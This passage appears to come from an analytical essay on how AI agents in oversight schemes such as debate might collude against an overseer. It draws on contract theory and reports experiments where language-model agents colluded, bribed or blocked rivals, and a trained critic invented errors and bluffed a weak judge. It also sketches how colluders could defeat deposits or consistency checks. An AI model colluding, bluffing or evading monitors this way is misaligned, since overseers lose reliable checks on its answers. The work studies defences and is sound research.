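In a harsher test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so Bob had to defend Alice when she was wrong, as a colluding critic would. At first he often missed obvious errors or accepted flawed mathematics. After training with a weakened judge, Alice's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates without the misleading instructions, although the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

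This suggests that reward can overcome an instruction to collude, but much of the improvement may have come from Alice learning to ignore her own instructions, since solving the problem correctly was probably her easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and leave learned misbehaviour to future work. An instruction in a prompt doesn't give a model a lasting goal to protect, so the result doesn't show what training would do to a critic that avoided certain arguments on purpose.

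Bob's training also didn't make him honest. When the judge was weak, he invented errors and bluffed, and further training didn't correct this. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques that persuaded the judge. With suitable limits, debate still raised Alice's peak accuracy on new problems to 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained without a critic, and kept the judge reliable for longer.

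Drexler's preference for fixed and varied models received less support. In preliminary tests, debates with separate critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than training without a critic. Such critics might be less likely to collude, but they may be too easy for a changing opponent to beat. Training two separate models together is another option, but Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed for the models.

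## The view that the overseer can make deals unprofitable

Economists who study collusion usually assume that agents will bargain whenever they would gain from it. They therefore look for collusion-proof contracts, under which no feasible side contract makes the colluders better off, rather than trying to keep the agents apart or relying on how the agents learn. This approach has produced strong theorems, and it suggests that small outside stakes needn't ruin an oversight scheme if payments between the agents lose enough of their value in transfer. But the theorems assume that the agents care about the rewards, that the overseer knows something about what they could gain elsewhere, and that they can't escape the penalties. An overseer of AI systems can't yet count on any of these conditions.

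### Bribing the supervisor

In the standard model, a principal, who corresponds to the overseer, hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to check it. In an example from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published 1986), a worker makes parts and an engineer tests a sample of them. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. The engineer can hide faulty parts but can't report good parts as faulty, because the worker could challenge the report.

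If the principal can see every payment, it can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the engineer's report. But if the worker and engineer can hide payments, the worker can buy a clean report for almost nothing, because an engineer on a fixed wage loses nothing by lying.

Changing the engineer's pay doesn't help in this example. If the principal rewards clean reports, the engineer hides the faults. If the principal rewards reports of faults, the engineer and the worker can share the reward, and the worker has no reason to make good parts. Tirole concludes that hidden payments make the engineer useless as a supervisor, whatever the principal pays.

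Hidden payments are often favours. Tirole mentions workers who avoid causing trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. No court enforces such bargains, so they depend mainly on long relationships. He thinks this helps explain why organisations move supervisors between jobs and hire outside consultants. It may also explain why supervisors often do no more than divide a fixed reward among the people they supervise. A debate judge who divides a fixed reward in this way can't be generous to both debaters at once, but could still collude with a favourite, a risk Tirole notes for supervisors too.

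A supervisor is more useful if it can find hard information about something the agent can't change. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) study a regulator that may discover that a firm uses a low-cost technology. The regulator can show the evidence to the legislature or claim to have found nothing. If the legislature doesn't learn this, the firm keeps some extra profit.

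Suppose this profit is 10. The firm will pay up to 10 for silence, so a regulator on a fixed salary would accept a bribe. If the legislature offers a reward of 10 for evidence, the firm can't beat it. A smaller reward may be enough, because bribes usually lose some of their value. They may expose both sides to prosecution, for example, or take the form of entertainment that the official would rather have had in cash. In the model, giving the regulator 1 costs the firm 1 + λ. If λ is 0.25, a bribe that costs the firm 10 is worth only 8 to the regulator, and a reward of 8 will match it. In general, the reward R must satisfy

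R ≥ B/(1 + λ),

where B is what the agent would lose if the supervisor reported the evidence.

If the regulator finds evidence in 30% of cases, a reward of 8 costs the legislature 2.4 per case on average. The legislature can't recover this by cutting the regulator's salary, because the model requires it to pay the regulator at least a minimum income in every case. It therefore has a reason to reduce B instead.

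The firm earns its extra profit by posing as a high-cost firm and making less effort than such a firm would need. Suppose e units of effort cost a firm e²/2, and the low-cost technology saves one unit. If the legislature pays for four units, a low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one needs only three and saves 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. If the legislature pays for only two units, the firm saves 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Demanding less effort therefore cuts the largest possible bribe by more than half, but raises production costs. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the threat of collusion leads to weaker incentives for regulated firms.

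### When payments lose value

The loss in transfer also matters for the earlier model, in which a proposer with an outside stake of a pays a critic with an outside stake of b to stay silent. Raising the reward g for exposing a flaw didn't prevent a deal there, but the model assumed that the critic received the full payment. Suppose instead that the critic receives only a fraction k of it. Like the original model, this version is an illustration and doesn't come from a study.

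The critic's minimum is still g − b, but only k(g + a) of the proposer's maximum now arrives. No deal is possible if g − b is larger than k(g + a), which simplifies to

(1 − k)g > ka + b.

With k = 0.7 and the earlier values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the right side is 0.24, so any g above 0.8 prevents a deal. At g = 1, the critic needs to receive 0.9. The proposer would have to give up about 1.29 to deliver that, but it will give up no more than 1.2. If k = 1, the left side is always zero, so raising g has no effect.

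| Share of a payment that arrives (k) | g must be larger than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 29.8 |
| 1 | No value is enough |

The overseer can therefore try to make payments less efficient as well as raise the reward. Distrust between the agents also makes payments less efficient. If the critic thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposer won't return a favour, the promise of a favour that would lower the proposer's reward by 1 is worth only 0.7 to the critic.

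The required reward also grows with the outside stakes. If the proposer's stake were 1,000 instead of 0.2, g would have to be larger than about 2,334. The superintelligent agents that Yudkowsky worries about might see control of the world as their outside stake, and a debate is unlikely to offer a large enough reward to outweigh that. The condition is more useful for systems with modest interests outside the debate.

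An overseer might also pay the critic more than the proposer loses. Suppose the proposer still loses 1 when the critic exposes a flaw, but the critic gets 1.4. Even if payments lose no value, the critic would want at least 1.3 to stay silent, which is more than the proposer's limit of 1.2. However, the two could now gain 0.4 between them each time the proposer deliberately makes a mistake for the critic to find. The worker and engineer in Tirole's example could profit from faulty parts in the same way.

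If payments lose enough value in transfer, the overseer can prevent both kinds of deal. With k = 0.7, the critic can deliver at most 0.98 of its 1.4 to the proposer, which doesn't cover the proposer's loss of 1. Any reward between 0.94 and about 1.43 discourages both silence and planted flaws, and the constant-sum reward of 1 is in this range. With k = 1, no reward discourages both.

### When the agents have private information

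In these examples, each agent knows what a deal is worth to the other. Real colluders often don't, which can help the overseer. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) treats collusion as a contracting problem in its own right. Its model has the following order of events.

1. Each agent learns its own private information, such as its costs.
2. The overseer offers a main contract, and each agent accepts or rejects it.
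3. A third party that doesn't know the agents' private information proposes a side contract.
4. If every agent accepts, the side contract binds them all. If any agent refuses, they act independently.
5. The agents make their reports under the main contract.

The third party is a modelling device that represents the best the agents could do with a trustworthy go-between who could enforce their agreement. Even this go-between faces much the same problem as the overseer, since each agent will lie about its private information if it gains by lying. The side contract has to leave each agent enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and it can't pay out more than it takes in.

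For example, suppose the most a proposer would pay for silence is either 1.2 or 0.95, and the least a critic would accept is either 0.9 or 1.15. Each agent knows only its own figure, and all four combinations are equally likely. In three of them, both agents could gain from a deal. A fixed price of 0.92 rules out one of these deals, and a fixed price of 1.17 rules out another. A side contract could instead vary the price according to the figures the agents report. But to achieve all three deals, it would have to leave the agents a combined average profit of at least 0.125 to get them to report truthfully, and the deals create only 0.1 on average.

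Some profitable deals therefore fail, but the agents can still make two of the three by using a fixed price. The overseer has to design the main contract to take advantage of private information, which isn't enough protection on its own.

When looking for such a contract, the overseer can ignore those that would lead to collusion. This is the collusion-proofness principle, and Laffont and Martimort prove a version of it for their model. It holds because the overseer can usually build the results of a side contract into the main one. Suppose an agent gains 10 by hiding some information and pays its supervisor 9 to keep quiet. The overseer could instead pay the supervisor 9 for the information and let the agent keep 1. Both would end up with the same amounts as before, and the overseer would pay the same total but learn the truth. The principle implies that the overseer gains nothing by allowing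 collusion, though preventing it may still cost money.

In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) prove that in many cases collusion costs the overseer nothing. They illustrate their method with a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier privately knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a standard auction, the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. The suppliers can collude by arranging for the loser to bid 1, which raises the buyer's payment to 1.

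Under Che and Kim's rules, the buyer always pays 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must then pay the winner's bid to have the winner do the job. In equilibrium, a supplier whose cost is θ bids 1/2 + θ/3. If the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first supplier does the job for 0.6 and earns 0.3, while the second keeps 0.07. Together they always earn 2/3 minus the cost of the job. The cheaper supplier already does the work, so collusion can't increase this total.

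Economists call this selling the firm to the agents, because the overseer gets a fixed amount and the agents keep the rest. It is harder to do when the agents jointly prefer a different outcome from the overseer's. To reach their preferred outcome, they would have to reward one another for revealing private information, and Che and Kim set the fixed amount so that too little is left for these rewards. The overseer doesn't need to know who organises the collusion or how the colluders divide their gains.

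The result holds only if the agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and collude only after accepting the main contract. If one agent's private information is correlated with another's, there must also be more than two agents, which is a serious problem for a debate between two copies of one model. The agents must also be able to bear losses. If the suppliers' costs are 0.9 and 0.95, they bid 0.8 and about 0.82, and the winner loses 0.1 while the loser loses about 0.13.

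In the example, the buyer can also see whether the supplier has done the job. An overseer who could check an answer that easily wouldn't need a debate. Selling the firm to debaters would mean charging them for all the harm a wrong answer caused, so somebody would eventually have to discover and measure that harm.

### Extortion

In Laffont and Martimort's model, agents act independently if one of them refuses a side contract. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, consider colluders who can punish a refusal. One party can commit to sending the overseer a damaging report unless the other accepts its terms. It can use this threat to extract a payment even when the two have nothing to gain jointly.

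Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that the overseer gains nothing by hiring a supervisor who has less bargaining power than the agent. In their model, the agent knows everything the supervisor knows. The agent can use threats to take any profit the supervisor would make, and the supervisor ends up approving whatever the agent wants to report. A supervisor with more bargaining power than the agent can still be worth hiring under some conditions, although threats always leave the overseer worse off in the case they study in detail.

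They argue that this helps explain the success of two reforms. In an experiment in India, some firms were randomly assigned pollution auditors instead of choosing their own. The auditors reported more pollution, and the firms reduced it. In 2011, Italy began randomly assigning auditors of town budgets, whom mayors had previously chosen. Towns then collected more property tax and ran larger surpluses, especially where the risk of corruption was high. Both results fit the theory, but auditors may also have become stricter simply because they no longer needed to please the people who hired them.

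An AI agent that can choose its own reviewer, or replace one it dislikes, has the same advantage as the Indian firms. The overseer can remove this advantage by assigning reviewers itself. In a debate between two copies of one model, neither side has an obvious advantage, but a critic could threaten to invent a flaw in a correct answer. This threat would be believable if the judge is weak, since the trained critic in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues did invent errors. A larger reward for exposing flaws would make the critic harder to bribe, but would also make false accusations more profitable. It therefore matters a great deal how well the overseer can tell true accusations from false ones, although Baliga's *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* shows that a supervisor whose claims nobody can verify may still be worth hiring.

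### Agents with nothing to pay

An agent with no money can't pay a bribe in advance. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) analyses this case with an architect and a builder who have no savings and can't receive negative wages. The builder can tell from the plans whether the architect worked hard, but nobody else can observe the builder's effort. If the client pays them only when the building succeeds, they can pay each other only out of those wages.

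A promise to share a wage can weaken the incentive to earn it. Suppose the builder's effort costs 0.2 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. A wage of 0.5 for success is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, since it raises the builder's expected pay by 0.2. If the builder promises the architect 0.1 of this wage, the effort raises the builder's expected pay by only 0.16, which is less than it costs, and the builder will stop working. The client can therefore rule out some side contracts by changing how it divides the same total between the two.

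This doesn't rule out every bribe. Suppose the client pays the architect only if the builder reports that the architect worked hard. An architect who did nothing can offer the builder part of that wage in return for a false report, and the builder loses nothing by agreeing. Baliga and Sjöström find that the client can't do better with such reports than by delegating, which in many cases means paying only one of the two and letting that one hire the other.

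Secrecy can also make promises harder to enforce. If the client pays wages secretly and sometimes pays nothing, an agent that has promised a bribe can claim it wasn't paid. If reports are secret, the agent paying the bribe can't check whether it got what it paid for. In *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), Baliga and Sjöström add a clause that rewards a third party for revealing collusion, and keep secret whether it has done so, so anyone considering colluding with this third party must expect betrayal.

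Debate normally lacks this protection, because both debaters read the transcript and the proposer can see whether the critic kept its promise. The overseer could let each debater send the judge a private message as well, but then the judge wouldn't hear the other debater's reply to any accusation in it. The overseer would also have to hide the verdict for a while, or the proposer could work out from it what the critic had said.

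These results assume that colluders are no better than the overseer at making contracts. Human colluders are probably worse, since their agreements are often illegal. AI agents may have an advantage, though, because programs that can read one another's code can make conditional promises that each can check, and an overseer can't make promises to them this way.

### Leniency and deposits

Competition authorities try to turn colluders against one another through leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel.

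Leniency may not be enough if the other colluders can retaliate. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposed rule for pricing algorithms that addresses this problem. If one seller cuts its price and the others respond by cutting theirs, the authority compensates the first seller for its lost income. In theory the authority never has to pay, because the guarantee makes every seller want to be the first to defect. The same idea could break an agreement like the one in Christiano's cookie game, where each agent keeps to the deal because it fears losing the other's cooperation.

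Overseers can also demand deposits. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, 2017) applies this idea to a client that sends the same computation to two cloud providers and compares the results, which works unless both return the same false result. To stop them from agreeing on one, the client uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. Dong proves that, under certain assumptions, rational providers won't collude. The client has to pay for the computation twice but avoids much more expensive cryptographic checks.

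A deposit can make colluding providers distrust each other. Suppose each provider saves 5 by making up a result, and a provider whose result proves wrong forfeits a deposit of 20 to the other. A provider that agrees to cheat but then does the computation gives up the saving of 5 and gains the deposit of 20, for a net gain of 15. The providers could remove this incentive with their own smart contract that makes a traitor pay the other more than 15. The overseer's deposits can therefore fail if the colluders can demand deposits from each other.

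In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deposits on agents controlled by language models. Ten agents chose from a shared pool of 1,000 tasks, each worth 100. Between two and five of them could collude, either by giving way to one another so that non-colluding agents got less work, or by physically blocking those agents.

1. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins and gets it back if it behaves honestly.
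2. A colluder can report its partners anonymously before they carry out their plan, but must put down a second deposit.
3. The manager watches whether the accused agents act as the report predicted.
4. If they do, the first agent to report receives its partners' deposits. If they don't, it loses its second deposit.

Without a deposit, all three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4) always colluded. Liu and colleagues then tried deposits of up to 4,000 and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 0, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only at a deposit of 2,500. At a temperature of 1, all three models' collusion rates came close to zero only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

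They also removed parts of the scheme one at a time.

| Part removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | With a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% |
| Reward for reporting | With a deposit of 500, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 53% to 67% |
| Deposit | All three models colluded every time |

The first result fits the theory that colluders keep quiet if they fear retaliation. But the models didn't consistently respond to their payoffs. When there was no reward for reporting, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell as the deposit increased, then rose to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, although a larger penalty should have made collusion less attractive.

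The deposits were also much smaller than the theory required. Liu and colleagues prove that reporting is profitable if the deposit is at least half the number of tasks multiplied by the profit on each. With 1,000 tasks and a profit of 100, that is a deposit of 50,000. The formula covers the case where two colluders take every task, so smaller deposits could be enough in practice. But the models may also have responded to being told that collusion carried a penalty, without working out whether the penalty was large enough.

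In another test with real robots, two arms competed to pick up blocks while a robot car moved around them. Without the rules, one arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other, and the car made the two arms bid against each other. With the rules, the models avoided collusion, and some announced that they weren't colluding. The experiments suggest that such rules can influence language models, at least when the manager can see the collusion. A manager can see that a car is blocking an arm, but may not be able to tell whether a critic missed a subtle flaw or deliberately ignored it.

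The overseer may be able to detect collusion statistically, without a confession. In *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection*, the principal compares each agent's average output over many rounds with the average expected from independent agents. If both agents' averages are too far off, the principal penalises both from then on. Suppose the random variation in each output covers a range of 1, and the principal tolerates a difference of 0.1 from the expected average. The chance of wrongly flagging an honest agent is then at most 27% after 100 rounds, and less than 0.01% after 500.

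The guarantee requires unlimited repetition, and agents can still profit from collusion over a finite number of rounds. The principal must also know what honest agents would produce. In a debate, the overseer could estimate this by planting known flaws and counting how many the critic reports. This would work only if the critic couldn't tell the planted flaws from real ones.

### What an overseer can offer an AI

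Rewards and deposits deter deals only if the agents act to gain or keep them. Training uses rewards to change a model, but the trained model may not pursue those rewards. The size of a reward may also not matter in the way the theory assumes, because some common training methods rescale rewards before using them. Multiplying every reward by ten may therefore have no effect.

After training, an overseer might offer something else, such as computing time that the agent can use for its own purposes. The agent would have to believe the offer, and models that developers often test with invented scenarios have some reason to doubt it. An agent that owns nothing can't put down a deposit, so the overseer could give it a balance of computing time and threaten to take it away. But if the balance is valuable enough to work as a deposit, the agent could also use it to bribe another agent. Making the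 balance non-transferable would help, although the agent might still find a way to use it on another agent's behalf.

The overseer also needs some idea of the agents' outside stakes. A regulator can estimate how much a firm would gain from hiding its costs, but nobody can reliably measure what an AI system would gain from getting a false answer accepted. The theorems by Che and Kim and by Mookherjee and Tsumagari assume that the overseer knows how likely the different possibilities are, though they don't require it to know each agent's private information. An overseer could allow for its ignorance by choosing a very large g, but this would encourage extortion and false accusations.

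Idowu and colleagues suggest that an overseer could penalize an agent by lowering its reward, taking away its tools or excluding it from future work. But a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent, and it isn't clear whether the new version should inherit the old one's record. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect the rewards for reporting. An agent that has learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion may have nothing to report. Penalties may also work less well once agents have learned to collude.

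Some measures depend less on what an AI system wants. An overseer can assign critics at random, keep reports confidential and stop agents from transferring resources to one another. These measures reduce k or make promises harder to enforce, so they should hinder paid silence whatever payment the agents want. But they don't prevent a critic from staying silent for its own reasons. Two debaters that both want the judge to accept the same false answer, for example, may not need to pay each other.

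## Do the agents share the same beliefs?

As proved earlier, debaters with strictly opposed payoffs have nothing to bargain over if both assign the same probabilities to the outcomes. If they disagree about the probabilities, both may expect to gain from a plan that can benefit only one of them. Copies of one model probably disagree too little for this to matter much in standard debate. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so an overseer learns less from comparing their reports than from comparing those of independent agents.

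### How opposed debaters can both expect to gain

A reader raised this problem in 2020 in response to Kovařík's argument for strictly opposed rewards. Suppose one AI system wants a button pressed and another wants it left unpressed. The first believes a physical constant is 123, and the second believes it is 124. They could work together to build a third system that measures the constant and presses the button only if the result is 123, and each would expect to get its way. Kovařík accepted the point and gave a simpler example. If you think a piece of food is chocolate, and somebody who hates you thinks it is poison, you will both be happy for you to eat it.

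Debaters could make a similar arrangement about the verdict. Suppose Alice and Bob would each win an honest debate half the time. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so each expects 0. They agree instead to let an irrelevant fact decide the winner, such as whether it rained in Oslo on a certain day. Bob will argue badly and lose if it rained, and Alice will do so if it didn't. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, and Bob thinks it is 0.4.

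| | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| It didn't rain | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1 | 1 |
| Expected payoff, by each debater's own probabilities | | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The debaters' payoffs add up to zero whether or not it rains in Oslo, but their expected payoffs, each calculated from that debater's own beliefs, add up to 0.6. Both debaters therefore prefer a bet that makes the judge's verdict depend on the rain to an honest debate.

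The debaters can find a bet that both would accept whenever their probabilities differ, even if both probabilities are on the same side of 50%. If Alice's probability of rain were 0.9 and Bob's 0.6, Bob would refuse the bet above. But they could agree that Alice wins 70% of the time if it rains and never if it doesn't. Alice would then expect to win 63% of the time, and Bob would expect to win 58% of the time. Larger rewards don't discourage these bets, because multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies both expected gains by ten.

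The debaters still have to keep to the bet, and once they learn what the weather was, the loser would rather return to an honest debate. The button plan avoids this problem if neither system can stop the third one after starting it. Debaters that can read each other's code might instead build the promise to keep the bet into their programs.

### Why a common prior rules out such bets

Two agents have a common prior if they started from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have since observed. Their different observations may still lead them to disagree. But if Alice knows that Bob's evidence is as good as hers, his willingness to bet against rain gives her a reason to think rain is less likely.

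Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. For example, suppose two people know nothing about how a coin is biased, and each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep announcing revised probabilities until the numbers match.

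The proof is an averaging argument.

1. Take all the possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge.
2. Alice's private evidence divides these possibilities into groups. Her probability is common knowledge, so it must be the same in every group, and her average over all the groups is that same number.
3. Bob's evidence divides the same possibilities into different groups, but his average over them also equals his own probability.
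4. Since they share a prior, both averages are the same quantity, so their probabilities are equal.

The same reasoning rules out the bet on the weather. If it were common knowledge that Alice and Bob both expected to gain, their average gains over the open possibilities, calculated from the same prior, would both be positive. But their payoffs add up to zero in each of those possibilities, so their average gains also add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

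Two debaters may both want to bet even when each knows that the other does. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) shows this with an example that also works for a bet on the weather. Alice and Bob agree on all the probabilities below. One of five signals occurs, but neither debater can distinguish all five.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and rain | Chance of this signal and no rain | Alice confuses it with | Bob confuses it with |
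|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | None | 4 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Alice knows it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the chance of rain is 2/3. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the chance of no rain is 2/3. Both want to bet at even odds, and both would still accept after checking that the other has reason to accept, but the expected gain disappears if they reason further.

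1. If the signal is 1, Bob knows that rain is likely and refuses to bet.
2. If Alice knows only that the signal is 1 or 2, Bob's acceptance would tell her that it is 2, which makes rain unlikely. She refuses, as she would on signal 5.
3. If Bob knows only that the signal is 4 or 5, Alice's acceptance would tell him that it is 4, which makes rain likely. He refuses.
4. The bet can therefore go ahead only on signal 3, when the chance of rain is exactly one half and neither expects to gain. If they dislike risk even slightly, they don't bet.

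Milgrom and Stokey's general theorem covers any kind of trade. It assumes that the traders don't like risk for its own sake, that they agree on how to interpret new evidence, that they had no worthwhile trades left before the new evidence arrived, and that it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade. The traders may start with different opinions about the weather, as long as they have already made all the bets they want on it. Debaters about to begin an honest debate haven't made any such bets, so the theorem protects the overseer only if the debaters also share a prior.

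This protection depends entirely on the agents having a common prior. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) uses a geometric argument to show that agents' beliefs can come from a common prior if and only if there is no bet that both sides would always expect to win. If the agents' beliefs can't have come from a common prior, such a bet exists, though they may not find it.

The theorems also require strong assumptions about how agents reason. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, by Lederman, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating them in the theorem. Two of them are that the agents commonly know that they share a particular prior and that each revises it by the standard rule of probability. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree anyway, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic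 errors. Language models can give different probabilities when somebody rewords a question, so they don't meet these conditions exactly either.

### The best joint plan is a bet

Debaters with different priors might do more than bet on one event. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy two parties should choose for a machine that will act for both of them, such as a couple's household robot or an AI system shared by two nations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, as each party judges by its own beliefs.

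In his example, a robot will give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the camera shows red and to Bob when it shows green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

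Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy works this way. The two parties start with weights w_A and w_B, which reflect how much priority each has. After the machine has observed o, it should choose the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(o) × E_A + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B.

P_A(o) is the probability Alice gave to what the machine observed, and E_A is the value she now expects from the action, given her own beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. The party that predicted the observations better therefore gains influence. If the two start with equal weights, seeing a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. A machine with fixed weights can't match this policy.

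When debaters have opposed payoffs and equal weights, Critch's rule gives the win to whichever of them thought the observed event more likely. Alice gave rain a probability of 0.7 and Bob gave it 0.4, so she wins if it rained and he wins if it didn't, as in their bet on Oslo. If the two share all their beliefs, the weights never change and there is nothing to bet on.

The result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Before they know each other's beliefs, each might learn something from the other's opinion, or misstate its own to get better terms. Private information would therefore make such a bet harder to arrange, as it does with other side contracts.

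### Copies have little to bet on

Kovařík replied to the reader that he had assumed the debaters were copies of each other, which would eliminate most of these cases. He couldn't see how copies would come to disagree during a debate. For bets, this is a good reply, because two copies that read the same text give the same probabilities. They may receive different instructions and reason in private, but a common prior allows for these differences in information.

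Near-copies should also be fairly safe. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far a group's beliefs are from having a common prior, a distance it calls δ. If the most anyone can win or lose is 1, it can't be common knowledge that every side expects to gain δ. With δ = 0.02, at least one agent would expect to gain less than 0.02 from any bet they could all openly agree on, so a small cost of arranging the bet would make it pointless. Hellman also shows that δ can only shrink as the agents learn more.

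Disagreement about who will win the debate can help the overseer by discouraging a deal, whereas disagreement about the weather encourages one. Suppose that each debater, after preparing its case, overconfidently thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then values an honest debate at 0.4 instead of 0. Both would turn down a deal to stay silent and leave the verdict to chance unless their outside stakes were larger than 0.4.

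An overseer that follows Drexler's advice to use models with different histories loses some of the protection that copies provide. The loss may be small, because models from rival companies seem to have similar beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That figure probably overstates how closely the models agree, since two forecasters that say about 50% to everything make nearly the same error each time, even if their small departures from 50% are unrelated. The models could still find something to bet on, but only among questions that the debate gives them no reason to discuss.

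### Copies share mistakes

The similarity that prevents bets causes other problems. Copies can predict each other's choices, which might let them cooperate without communicating. They may also have the same blind spots, so that Bob misses the same flaws in Alice's answer that she does. This isn't collusion, because neither debater is holding anything back, but the judge still doesn't learn about the flaws.

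The size of the problem depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

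p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second comes from the models' tendency to err together. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both models accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20% |

Perfect copies would have a correlation of 1, so the second model would add nothing. The two middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They used one type of probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

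Choosing a checker from another family made little difference. With the same type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families was slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which suggests that the checker's accuracy should matter more to an overseer than which company made it. When Gorbett and colleagues looked at the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

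More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. These matches were more common when both models came from the same company, and also when both were accurate, even if they came from different companies.

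Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

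Debate might use that 98.4% better than a vote, since one model with the right answer can argue for it. None of these experiments rewarded models for finding each other's mistakes, as debate does, so they may overstate how many flaws a trained critic would miss, although reward can't make a critic report a flaw it has no way of noticing.

An overseer can catch some shared errors without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, the overseer knows they share an error. But this check misses two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Colluding models could presumably pass it too, by answering consistently.

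### Using one agent's report to test another's

If the agents' private information is correlated, an overseer can use each agent's report as evidence about what the other should report. In contract theory, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how a principal can exploit this correlation when the agents don't collude.

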